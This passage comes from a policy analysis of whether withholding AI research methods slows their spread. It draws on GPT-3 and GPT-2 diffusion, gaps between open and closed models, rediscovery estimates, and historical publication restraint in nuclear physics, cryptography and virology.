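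OpenAI was in a much stronger position. Each user needed an account and a key, a code that identifies the customer, and Kahn notes that the user paid for every request. A company that sells access can set terms of use, limit the number of requests, raise the price or cut off a customer. It can act after a program has become public, and it can act against one user who is planning fraud without affecting thousands who are writing software, neither of which is possible once a paper has been published.

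This control depends on the company's willingness to use it. OpenAI earned money from every step AutoGPT took and was developing its own tools for ChatGPT, so it had little commercial reason to discourage agents in general. A customer OpenAI refused could also switch to a competitor's model, although agents using those models were much weaker in the 2023 tests.

Downloadable models are a more serious limit. Nathan Benaich, an investor, told Kahn in April 2023 that agents might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4. At the time, Vicuna completed none of the tasks in Yang and colleagues' tests. Three years later, Wizwand's *Complex Reasoning on GAIA Text*, a third-party table of scores, listed the open-weight MiniMax-M2 at 75.7% on GAIA's text questions and GPT-5 at 76.4%. Someone who runs MiniMax-M2 on their own machines needs no key, and no provider can refuse them.

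A publication control can restrict more in agent training than it could with AutoGPT. Training requires chips, whereas Richards needed only a computer and an OpenAI account, and it produces recipes, datasets and weights. Controlling the release of these could delay other developers who want to train their own agents, but it would not affect the capable agents that people have already downloaded.

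## How methods spread and how long withholding delays them

Withholding a paper delays other developers only until they learn the method another way or discover it themselves. How soon that happens depends on how many people know the method, whether a product reveals how it works, and how many other teams are working on the same problem.

### Routes other than the paper

Papers and code reach the most people, but releasing a model's weights also reveals part of how it was made, because anyone who runs the model has to know its architecture. Buck, a safety researcher who works outside the large labs and often talks to their staff, points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the mix of training data usually stays hidden.

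Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, and researchers also gossip across companies. Buck hears about one company from friends at another, and reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling law before DeepMind published it. They may have heard about it or worked it out themselves. But labs don't hear about everything. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew how it was training models to reason. A commenter on the essay had the impression that far more information passes between labs than from labs to developers of open models. If so, leaks mostly help companies that already have many chips.

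Some methods also show in a product's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick, which outsiders may never notice, with the concept of a reasoning model, which they can easily notice and copy. Buck estimates that OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months before releasing it in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier, in the month of o1's release. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted at least ten months while o1 was secret but only about four after its release, though DeepSeek may have started work before o1 came out.

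Competitors can also copy an ability without learning the method behind it, by training their own model on a product's answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that these labs' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. That phrase is imprecise, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the claim. But if the claim is even partly right, keeping training methods secret protects less of a lab's lead than it seems to.

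A university usually doesn't sell products, so outsiders can't infer its methods from a product until a company adopts them. But the methods can still spread through seminars, visitors and students who leave for jobs in industry.

### What it takes to keep a method secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how AI developers could protect their methods. They list 44 ways someone might obtain a method without permission, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stolen credentials, weaknesses in access controls, ways around those controls, attacks specific to AI, intelligence gathering from people, access to data or networks, physical access, and supply chain attacks. Thirty-eight of the 44 come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The other six apply particularly to methods, and five of those involve former employees, conversation or surveillance.

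The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident at a conference or a party. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine what its employees know in the same way, and the most valuable methods are not necessarily the hardest to pass on. The company's own AI tools are also a risk, since a coding assistant that can read everything may show an employee something from a restricted project.

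The study defines five security levels, each for a stronger opponent. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Opponent | Opponent's resources | Examples of what it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security training; sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
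| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | No personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Remote work only from approved places; travel rules; review of publications |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work; security clearance; living quarters on site |

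Levels 1 and 2 are close to ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to interfere with daily work, and levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates, take years to prepare and perhaps require a government's help. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret areas, which is awkward because researchers in this field often combine ideas from several. The experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures are both burdensome and necessary against strong opponents, but disagreed about whether a given method is worth the trouble.

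A university group whose members work on their own laptops and discuss unfinished results with visitors might reach level 2. That may be enough today, because few people would bother to steal a method that its authors are about to publish. A rule that made such methods secret would make them worth stealing, and the groups holding them would struggle to protect them.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

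The most detailed history of how AI methods spread is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities. It covers GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, used public sources and consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful reproduction came after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built such a model on its own in those two years.

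The main obstacle for most developers was the cost of computation, followed by a shortage of people with experience of large training runs. Cottier estimates that the computation for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. Meta's run two years later cost about $1.7 million, partly because chips had improved. Methods were not a serious obstacle, since most were public.

DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the knowledge that such a large model would be so useful. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up imitation more than anything else he identified. Removing the technical details from the paper but letting OpenAI announce its results would have left the most important information public.

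Cottier also estimated how much published details and shared code mattered. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that tested RoPE, was trying to reproduce GPT-3 and had built a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

| What developers had or lacked | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All of a model's published training settings | Saved 8% of the computation needed to reproduce it | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's published settings | Saved EleutherAI one month | 0–3 months |
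| No suitable free training code | Cost EleutherAI two months | 1–6 months |
| No suitable free training code | Cost Meta two weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| No large dataset, or code to prepare one | Cost EleutherAI four weeks | 1–10 weeks |

The lack of code delayed the volunteers about four times as long as it delayed Meta. Withholding code therefore mainly slows the groups with the fewest engineers, while withholding an important idea can also slow the leading groups.

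Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made one of those discoveries about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He also estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He believes both delays slowed imitation significantly, but doesn't estimate by how much.

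Cottier acknowledges that many of these numbers are guesses, and they all come from one kind of model. GPT-3 mainly showed that larger models perform better, and acting on that took millions of dollars. A few people can test a method like FlashAttention on a handful of chips, so it should spread faster once it is public.

### The gap between closed and open models

More recent studies measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than it. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has not been closing.

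Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, about six. The gap is somewhat larger in computer security. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is at the upper end of that range.

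The true gap is probably wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed labs don't always release their best models.

These figures also don't show how long a method stays secret. Developers of open models often have less computing power, which would leave them behind even if they knew every method. Training on a closed model's answers narrows the gap, and Buck thinks it makes open developers' methods look more advanced than they are. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between companies. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much out of its computation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Some of this advantage may come from better data or engineering. Because their equation treats each company's advantage as constant from 2022 to 2025, it can't show how quickly secrets leak.

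Secrecy and better hardware together therefore give the large labs a lead of roughly three to seven months. A method that a university withholds might leak sooner, because universities have weaker security, or later, because no product reveals it.

### How long until someone else finds it

A simple model shows what determines the wait for independent rediscovery. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Five teams are looking for a method. Each has a yearly rediscovery rate of 0.2, so a team working alone would take five years on average.
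2. The rates add up to 1 a year, so the expected wait until one of the teams finds and publishes the method is 1 ÷ 1, or one year.
3. Suppose two of the teams would stay silent if they found it. The other three have a combined rate of 0.6, and the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.6 years, or 20 months.

If two of the five teams withhold a method, its publication is delayed by eight months on average. In a field of 50 teams, each with a publication rate of 0.02 per year, withholding by two would add only about two weeks. The actual time to publication varies widely around these averages. With three teams willing to publish, there is a 30% chance that none of them has published the method after two years.

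A researcher who has already found the method can delay its publication by 15 months on average by withholding it, because the other four teams have a combined rate of 0.8 discoveries per year.

The model relies on three assumptions, each of which can be false: teams work independently, their rates stay constant, and the method doesn't depend on other unpublished work.

- **Independence.** Teams read the same papers and use the same chips, so an idea may be obvious to all of them or to none. Suppose there is an even chance that every team's rate is 0.35 or that every team's rate is 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but the expected wait for five teams rises from 12 months to 27, because of the cases in which everyone overlooks the idea. With two teams silent, it rises to almost four years. A discovery is itself a sign that the idea was within reach, so a researcher who has just made one should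 expect a shorter wait than the average suggests.
- **Constant rates.** Better tools and new papers usually make a discovery easier over time. If each team's rate starts at 0.2 and doubles every year, the expected waits fall to about 8 and 11 months, and silence by two teams adds a little over three months.
- **Methods that build on each other.** If the silent teams also withhold earlier results that the others need, the remaining rates fall. Halving them would double the wait from 20 months to 40. Cottier describes the reverse process, in which each published tool or smaller model makes the next one easier to build, as a "diffusion cascade".

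### How far behind the field would be

A method can stay unknown for years without holding the field back by nearly as long, because other improvements continue. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the field loses, for good, a method worth 1.3 times as much computation. The cost is the time other progress takes to make up a factor of 1.3:

12 × log(1.3) / log(3) ≈ 2.9 months

This number should not be added to the rediscovery wait. If the method stayed unknown for 20 months, the field would be about three months behind during that time and would then catch up.

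The delay depends heavily on the rate of progress, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The same loss would delay a company by almost eight months if methods improve 1.5-fold a year, and by about six weeks if they improve tenfold. A frontier company that also buys more chips every year would catch up sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training computation grows about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold progress in methods, this growth reduces the delay to about five weeks.

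The calculation again assumes that methods don't affect each other. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was smaller than the separate gains implied. If the missing method overlapped with others to the same degree, the delay would be about two months. The delay would be longer for a method that makes later discoveries possible. If losing it also slowed the field's progress from threefold to 2.8-fold a year, the delay would grow by more than three weeks every year. The transformer may have been such a method, but most methods that bring small efficiency gains probably are not.

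### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now propose and test ideas themselves, which should shorten the time it takes to rediscover a withheld method. One system, The AI Scientist, wrote hundreds of papers on machine learning in a week. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a human researcher later independently pursued and published one of its more creative ideas. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that such a system can reach an idea before human researchers do.

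*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a long run in which an AI agent redesigned an unusual kind of image model. The agent rediscovered some well-known machine learning results but missed others, even though its instructions named them. Its training data may have included the results it rediscovered, so this is weak evidence that it could find a method nobody had published. The *AVO* agents that improved on FlashAttention-4 also started from public work.

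Cryptography offers a closer parallel. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not say whether the weaknesses were the same, but two companies with similar systems made the same type of discovery within months of each other. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a reason to expect others to follow.

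If AI tripled every team's rediscovery rate in the illustrative model, the expected wait for five teams would fall from a year to four months. If two of the teams stayed silent, that would add less than three months to the wait instead of eight. Teams that use the same few AI models may also try the same ideas, so they would tend to find a method at about the same time or all miss it.

If only the two silent teams have such systems, however, one of them would find the method after ten months on average, while the public would still wait 20 months for one of the other three to find it. Automated research could therefore make it harder to keep secrets from rivals with equally good models, while widening the gap between those rivals and everyone else.

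Which of these happens depends on who can use the best research models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' outputs. Others said that the need for revenue, leaks by staff and a habit of boasting about results work against secrecy.

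Buck estimates that a lab's private information would currently give a well-connected safety researcher only about two and a half months of advance knowledge. Competition now forces companies to release models soon after training them. Buck expects this to change if one company's AI systems speed up its research so much that it no longer fears being overtaken, since it could then delay releases and reveal less. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* likewise argues that companies may want to automate AI research in secret if a few months of it could produce extremely powerful systems. It also considers the objection that training such systems may require contact with customers, which would make secrecy harder.

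AI may weaken secrets that depend on nobody taking the trouble to work them out. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects AI to make some kinds of information too easy to obtain to count as trade secrets. A small change to a training program that others can test with little compute is probably harder to keep secret than a result that takes thousands of chips to confirm.

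Even if leading companies kept their improvements secret indefinitely, this would only slow the spread of older abilities. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that small developers could catch up much more slowly under such secrecy, but expect them to keep catching up as long as some progress is shared.

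## Voluntary restraint by researchers, journals and labs

A withheld method stays secret only while everyone who has found it keeps quiet. Where no law requires silence, secrecy depends on what researchers agree among themselves and on how journals, employers and funders treat those who withhold their work. Physicists, cryptographers and virologists tried this kind of restraint before AI researchers did.

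### Fission papers, 1939–1940

In January 1939, physicists in America learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results on this question private. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

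Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington also agreed.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. They believed laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, though only Columbia had been running an experiment like their first one. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to an American letter that had appeared in a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

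On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went better. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but withheld it after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

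Other physicists were withholding their work on fission, but in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen how it related to fission. Protests about the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although it had no legal power.

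By then German troops were overrunning France. One leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper or program online without going through an editor.

### Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing powerful new encryption methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared these papers would help other governments do the same. After several disputes, including one over export law, the American Council on Education formed a study group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel.

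*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearance, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. Instead, it proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, where possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the outcome.

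One member, the computer scientist George Davida, voted against the plan. The government had briefly placed one of his inventions under a secrecy order. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the scheme was still running, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

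Authors gave up very little under the scheme, so its record doesn't show what they would do if the NSA asked them to suppress a major discovery. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper of this kind might reach print before anyone had reviewed it.

Wallerstein also warns that cryptography was unusual. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Their reviewer used cryptography every day and could tell which results mattered. By contrast, the AI conference ICML alone accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020.

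### Bird flu, 2011–2013

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The US government asked an advisory board on biosecurity, which had no power to block publication, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the two papers.

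In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The journals were willing to remove the details if someone found a way to give them to scientists who needed them.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting for full publication unanimously on one and 12 to 6 on the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The details were public by the end of June, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

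In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues write in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* that they wanted time to explain the benefits and safety measures and to let governments review their rules. They extended the pause and ended it after about a year, saying some countries had met the conditions for resuming.

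This agreement lasted longer than the advice to remove details, and the researchers had practical reasons to keep it. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the groups, admitted that they were worried about a government ban. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the US agencies that did or funded such work also promised to observe the pause. A pause on experiments also avoids the question that troubled the journals, because when there is no new result, nobody has to decide who may see it.

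### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper, some of the code and the smallest of four models, with 117 million parameters, but withheld the other three. OpenAI's staff worried that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to write fake news.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to trace what happened next. A senior member of OpenAI said the decision was partly symbolic, because the company wanted to change publishing habits before more dangerous systems arrived. OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before Google, which it knew was working on similar models.

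Other groups soon built models of their own, and handled them differently.

| 2019 | Who | What they built | What they released |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a set of models specialised in fake news | Training code and smaller models; the largest at first only to researchers who asked by email |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempted copy of the largest GPT-2, which turned out weaker | Not the full-size model |
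| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | A model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2 | The whole model |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer | The whole model |

OpenAI released its largest model in November, partly because similar ones were already available. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success because about four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a comparable model.

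Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face held back its larger models, and AI21 did the same even though it thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights, a decision the senior member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity. Companies can order their staff to withhold work, but universities, which produced more than half of the papers at ICML in 2020, have much less power over what their researchers publish.

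Leahy had planned to release his model. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained how people might misuse it, but did not fully persuade him. Buck, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but that researchers needed to get used to being cautious before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once, because he didn't want to become known as the first person to break the norm. The Brown students, who had no such conversation, emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice, got no reply and released their model.

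Other companies' commercial interests made replication easier. The computation for a copy cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which might have deterred a student, but Google gave both student teams theirs free. All four projects in the table used Google's cloud service. One of the Brown students thought Google wanted research papers that would show off its chips. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish code that ran well on its chips. A company that sells computation gains when more people train large models, even if the original model's developer would prefer that they didn't.

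GPT-2 is better evidence about withholding models than about withholding methods. OpenAI published its method in the paper, and Leahy said the released code was "basically 80% of what you need". Reproducing the model still required an expensive training run, but using a method such as FlashAttention requires nothing comparable once its code is public.

The reaction to OpenAI's announcement also shows why people may not believe a warning. Researchers pointed out that GPT-2 was only a little better than earlier models on standard tests and that its methods were ordinary. Many already thought company labs took too much credit for their work, so they read the warning as advertising. Someone who calls their own result dangerous also implies that it is important because, as Shevlane observes, a new and powerful ability usually earns credit for the same reason that it creates risk.

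### Shared norms and impact statements

In March 2019, OpenAI and Partnership on AI hosted a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether labs should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree, but one leader at a large lab, who had recently designed its review process, left wanting to consider adding such a check. Partnership on AI can bring companies together and suggest rules, as it did with its types of delayed release, but it cannot make anyone follow them.

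Conferences can reach more researchers than any one company. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, asked authors to describe the wider effects of their work, and conferences also began to use ethics reviewers. But organisers regard rejecting a paper on ethical grounds as very harsh, so they usually ask for changes to the text. The NeurIPS organisers once searched the accepted papers for the word "surveillance". This could change how authors wrote about surveillance, but it did little about the many methods that might help someone build a surveillance system. Authors and reviewers also had to guess at the consequences, whereas OpenAI could watch how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2.

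Shevlane argues that reviewing papers one by one suits AI poorly, because progress comes from many small steps and no single paper looks dangerous. Delaying all of a lab's papers by a year could match the risk better, though it might seem arbitrary. It would avoid arguments over which results are dangerous, and would not draw attention to a paper by singling it out. But it would also hold back useful and harmless work.

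### The debate over interpretability research

Safety researchers have also argued about restraint in their own work. Interpretability researchers study how models work inside, partly in the hope of detecting deception. Understanding a model better may also help people improve it, and at least two papers on improving models were inspired by Anthropic's interpretability research.

Some interpretability researchers have proposed choosing an audience for each result. They would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely. For work in between, they could post on a specialist forum, where a larger share of readers care about safety, or put a paper online without submitting it to a conference. A fundamental insight into how networks store information would call for more caution than another example of a known effect. The researchers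 also warn that a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few results probably have most of the impact.

The replies differed widely:

- One researcher wanted to publish almost everything, since interpretability was far down the list of things to worry about.
- Another said that people should usually avoid research that is too risky to publish and choose a safer project.
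- A third thought that the work had done little for capabilities only because it was still so primitive. Understanding a model well enough to ensure its safety might require the ability to write one by hand, and that knowledge could make models much more powerful. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.
- A fourth wanted a large field that included universities, and feared that secrecy would paralyse newcomers.

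A stricter proposal would keep nearly all ideas about AI among trusted safety researchers. Its critics replied that nobody can define "trusted" without favouring their own friends, and that people who are afraid to discuss a subject think less clearly about it. They also argued that ideas are plentiful and that the valuable information is which ones work.

Nvidia's 2018 suggestion for speeding up softmax had little effect until Dao and colleagues showed in FlashAttention how well it worked for attention. An author who worries about a result might therefore gain more by withholding the tests and working code than by leaving out the idea. Withholding them would do less to slow a lab that can test many ideas quickly.

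Private circulation seems most useful for the rare result that a few colleagues could check and improve. For ordinary results, it would reduce a small chance of harm, but researchers would lose outside criticism and doctoral students would lose papers they need for their careers.

### The large labs' own secrecy

Large labs have become more secretive, often for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a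 paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now.

The best open-weight models lag behind closed ones by about six months, so an embargo of that length could last until competitors had caught up by other means. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) gives competition as the reason for DeepMind's policy. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models performed poorly. That is even harder to explain by safety, because publishing a poor test score would rarely help anyone build a dangerous system.

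Anthropic's reasons for withholding information are harder to separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but kept the right to redact anything non-public. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

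That explanation fits both safety and commercial motives, because information that speeds up a rival may increase the danger and also reduce Anthropic's lead. Anthropic has been more open in some ways than commercial motives alone would explain. Outside evaluators saw the evidence, published their main conclusions and could say which important parts were missing. But this doesn't show that safety was the reason for each redaction, and readers cannot check for themselves.

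The redactions matter because the evidence concerns risk as well as methods. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also said that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Christiano is right that facts about AI's abilities inform the public more than they help developers, a lab should publish how fast its research is progressing even if it withholds its methods. Speed and methods may be hard to separate in practice, and METR found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

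A lab that withholds research for safety should be willing to do so even when it loses money, and to publish results that embarrass it. It should also let someone outside the company check its reasons. Secrecy may slow the spread of a method whatever the motive, but if the motive is commercial, outsiders have little reason to expect the lab to keep withholding research once publication becomes profitable.

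### The least cautious finder decides

When several people have found the same method, any one of them can make it public. If each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do falls quickly as their number grows.

| Number of finders | All silent, if each is 90% likely to be | All silent, if each is 99% likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
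| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if all the finders mean well. If a method would do more harm than good, and each of ten finders has a 10% chance of misjudging this, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will publish it. If the method would do more good than harm, but each finder has only a 50% chance of recognising this, the chance that someone will publish it is still 99.9%. Independent decisions therefore lead to many harmful releases but rarely keep a beneficial method unpublished.

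Real finders are not independent, which can help or hurt. They can talk to one another and follow the majority, as Fermi did in 1939. But asking for advice about a secret means revealing at least part of it to more people. Finders who believe that rivals are close also have a reason to publish first. Joliot's group felt this pressure although it had fewer rivals than it thought. The Berkeley physicists in 1940 posed a different problem, since people who don't recognise a result as dangerous won't ask anyone about it.

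Researchers also need publications to advance their careers. Shevlane notes that advertisements for AI research jobs often ask for first-author papers at the main conferences, and that universities and company labs use publications to judge whom to promote. A large lab can reward secret work with salary and promotion, but a doctoral student who withholds a result may have nothing to show for a year's work, and the next student to find it publishes it instead. Publishing also brings outside researchers the citations and attention that might get them hired by a large lab.

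### Credit, pay and funding conditions

One remedy is to let researchers prove they found something first. The fission plan did this by lodging papers with journals. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Publication could take a long time, however, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 appeal for the release of research still withheld from the war.

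Today an author can post a hash of the paper, the short code mentioned earlier. This can settle who had the text first, but it doesn't show that the method works. Someone could also post hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct one. Until the author reveals the paper, nobody can cite it and an employer can't judge it. A trusted reviewer who read the paper and confirmed its results could solve some of these problems, but would also have to keep the paper secret.

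This remedy suits a delay of a few months with a fixed end date, because a student can tell an employer that a paper will appear in June. Students can't build a career on papers that may never appear.

Szilard wrote to the US government's uranium committee that young physicists should not have to sacrifice publication without compensation, and proposed a special fund to supplement their university salaries. An AI funder could do the same, or count confidential papers when it decides on a researcher's next grant. Money would not fully replace a public reputation, and the funder would need a way to avoid paying for results that are claimed to be dangerous but have little value.

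Funders can also attach conditions to a grant. In 1980 the US National Science Foundation gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant that required him to report any result that might need to be secret, and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording for one of its researchers, Ronald Rivest, and negotiated different terms. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

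A condition of this kind works only if researchers know which results to report. After the bird flu dispute, the US government adopted a policy that used two lists. Officials would look more closely at a federally funded project if it involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and could be expected to have any of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. AI has no equivalent lists, and DPO's many variants and uses suggest they would be hard to write.

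Grant conditions also miss people who don't need a grant. Epstein points out that even the 2024 version of the US policy on dangerous pathogens covers only government-funded research. A similar policy for AI could have applied to FlashAttention, which had government funding, but probably not to RoPE or AutoGPT, which came from private companies.

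## Legal powers over publication

Unlike a grant condition, a statute can bind everyone. The United States already has several statutes that limit what private researchers may disclose, but Congress wrote them for nuclear weapons, patents and the arms trade, so they fit AI methods poorly.

### What existing US law reaches

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Could it reach a university's AI paper or public code? |
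|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Information about nuclear weapons, or about making nuclear material or using it for energy | Anyone, including people who worked it out themselves | Disclosure that the person has reason to believe will harm the US or help another country | Only if the work is about those subjects |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that officials think would harm national security if it became public | The applicant and anyone else who knows of the order | Publishing the invention or seeking a patent abroad | Only if someone has applied for a patent |
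| Export controls | A transfer of listed goods, software or technology to another country or a foreign national | Companies, universities and individuals | Transfer without a licence | Rarely, because published work and most university research are exempt |
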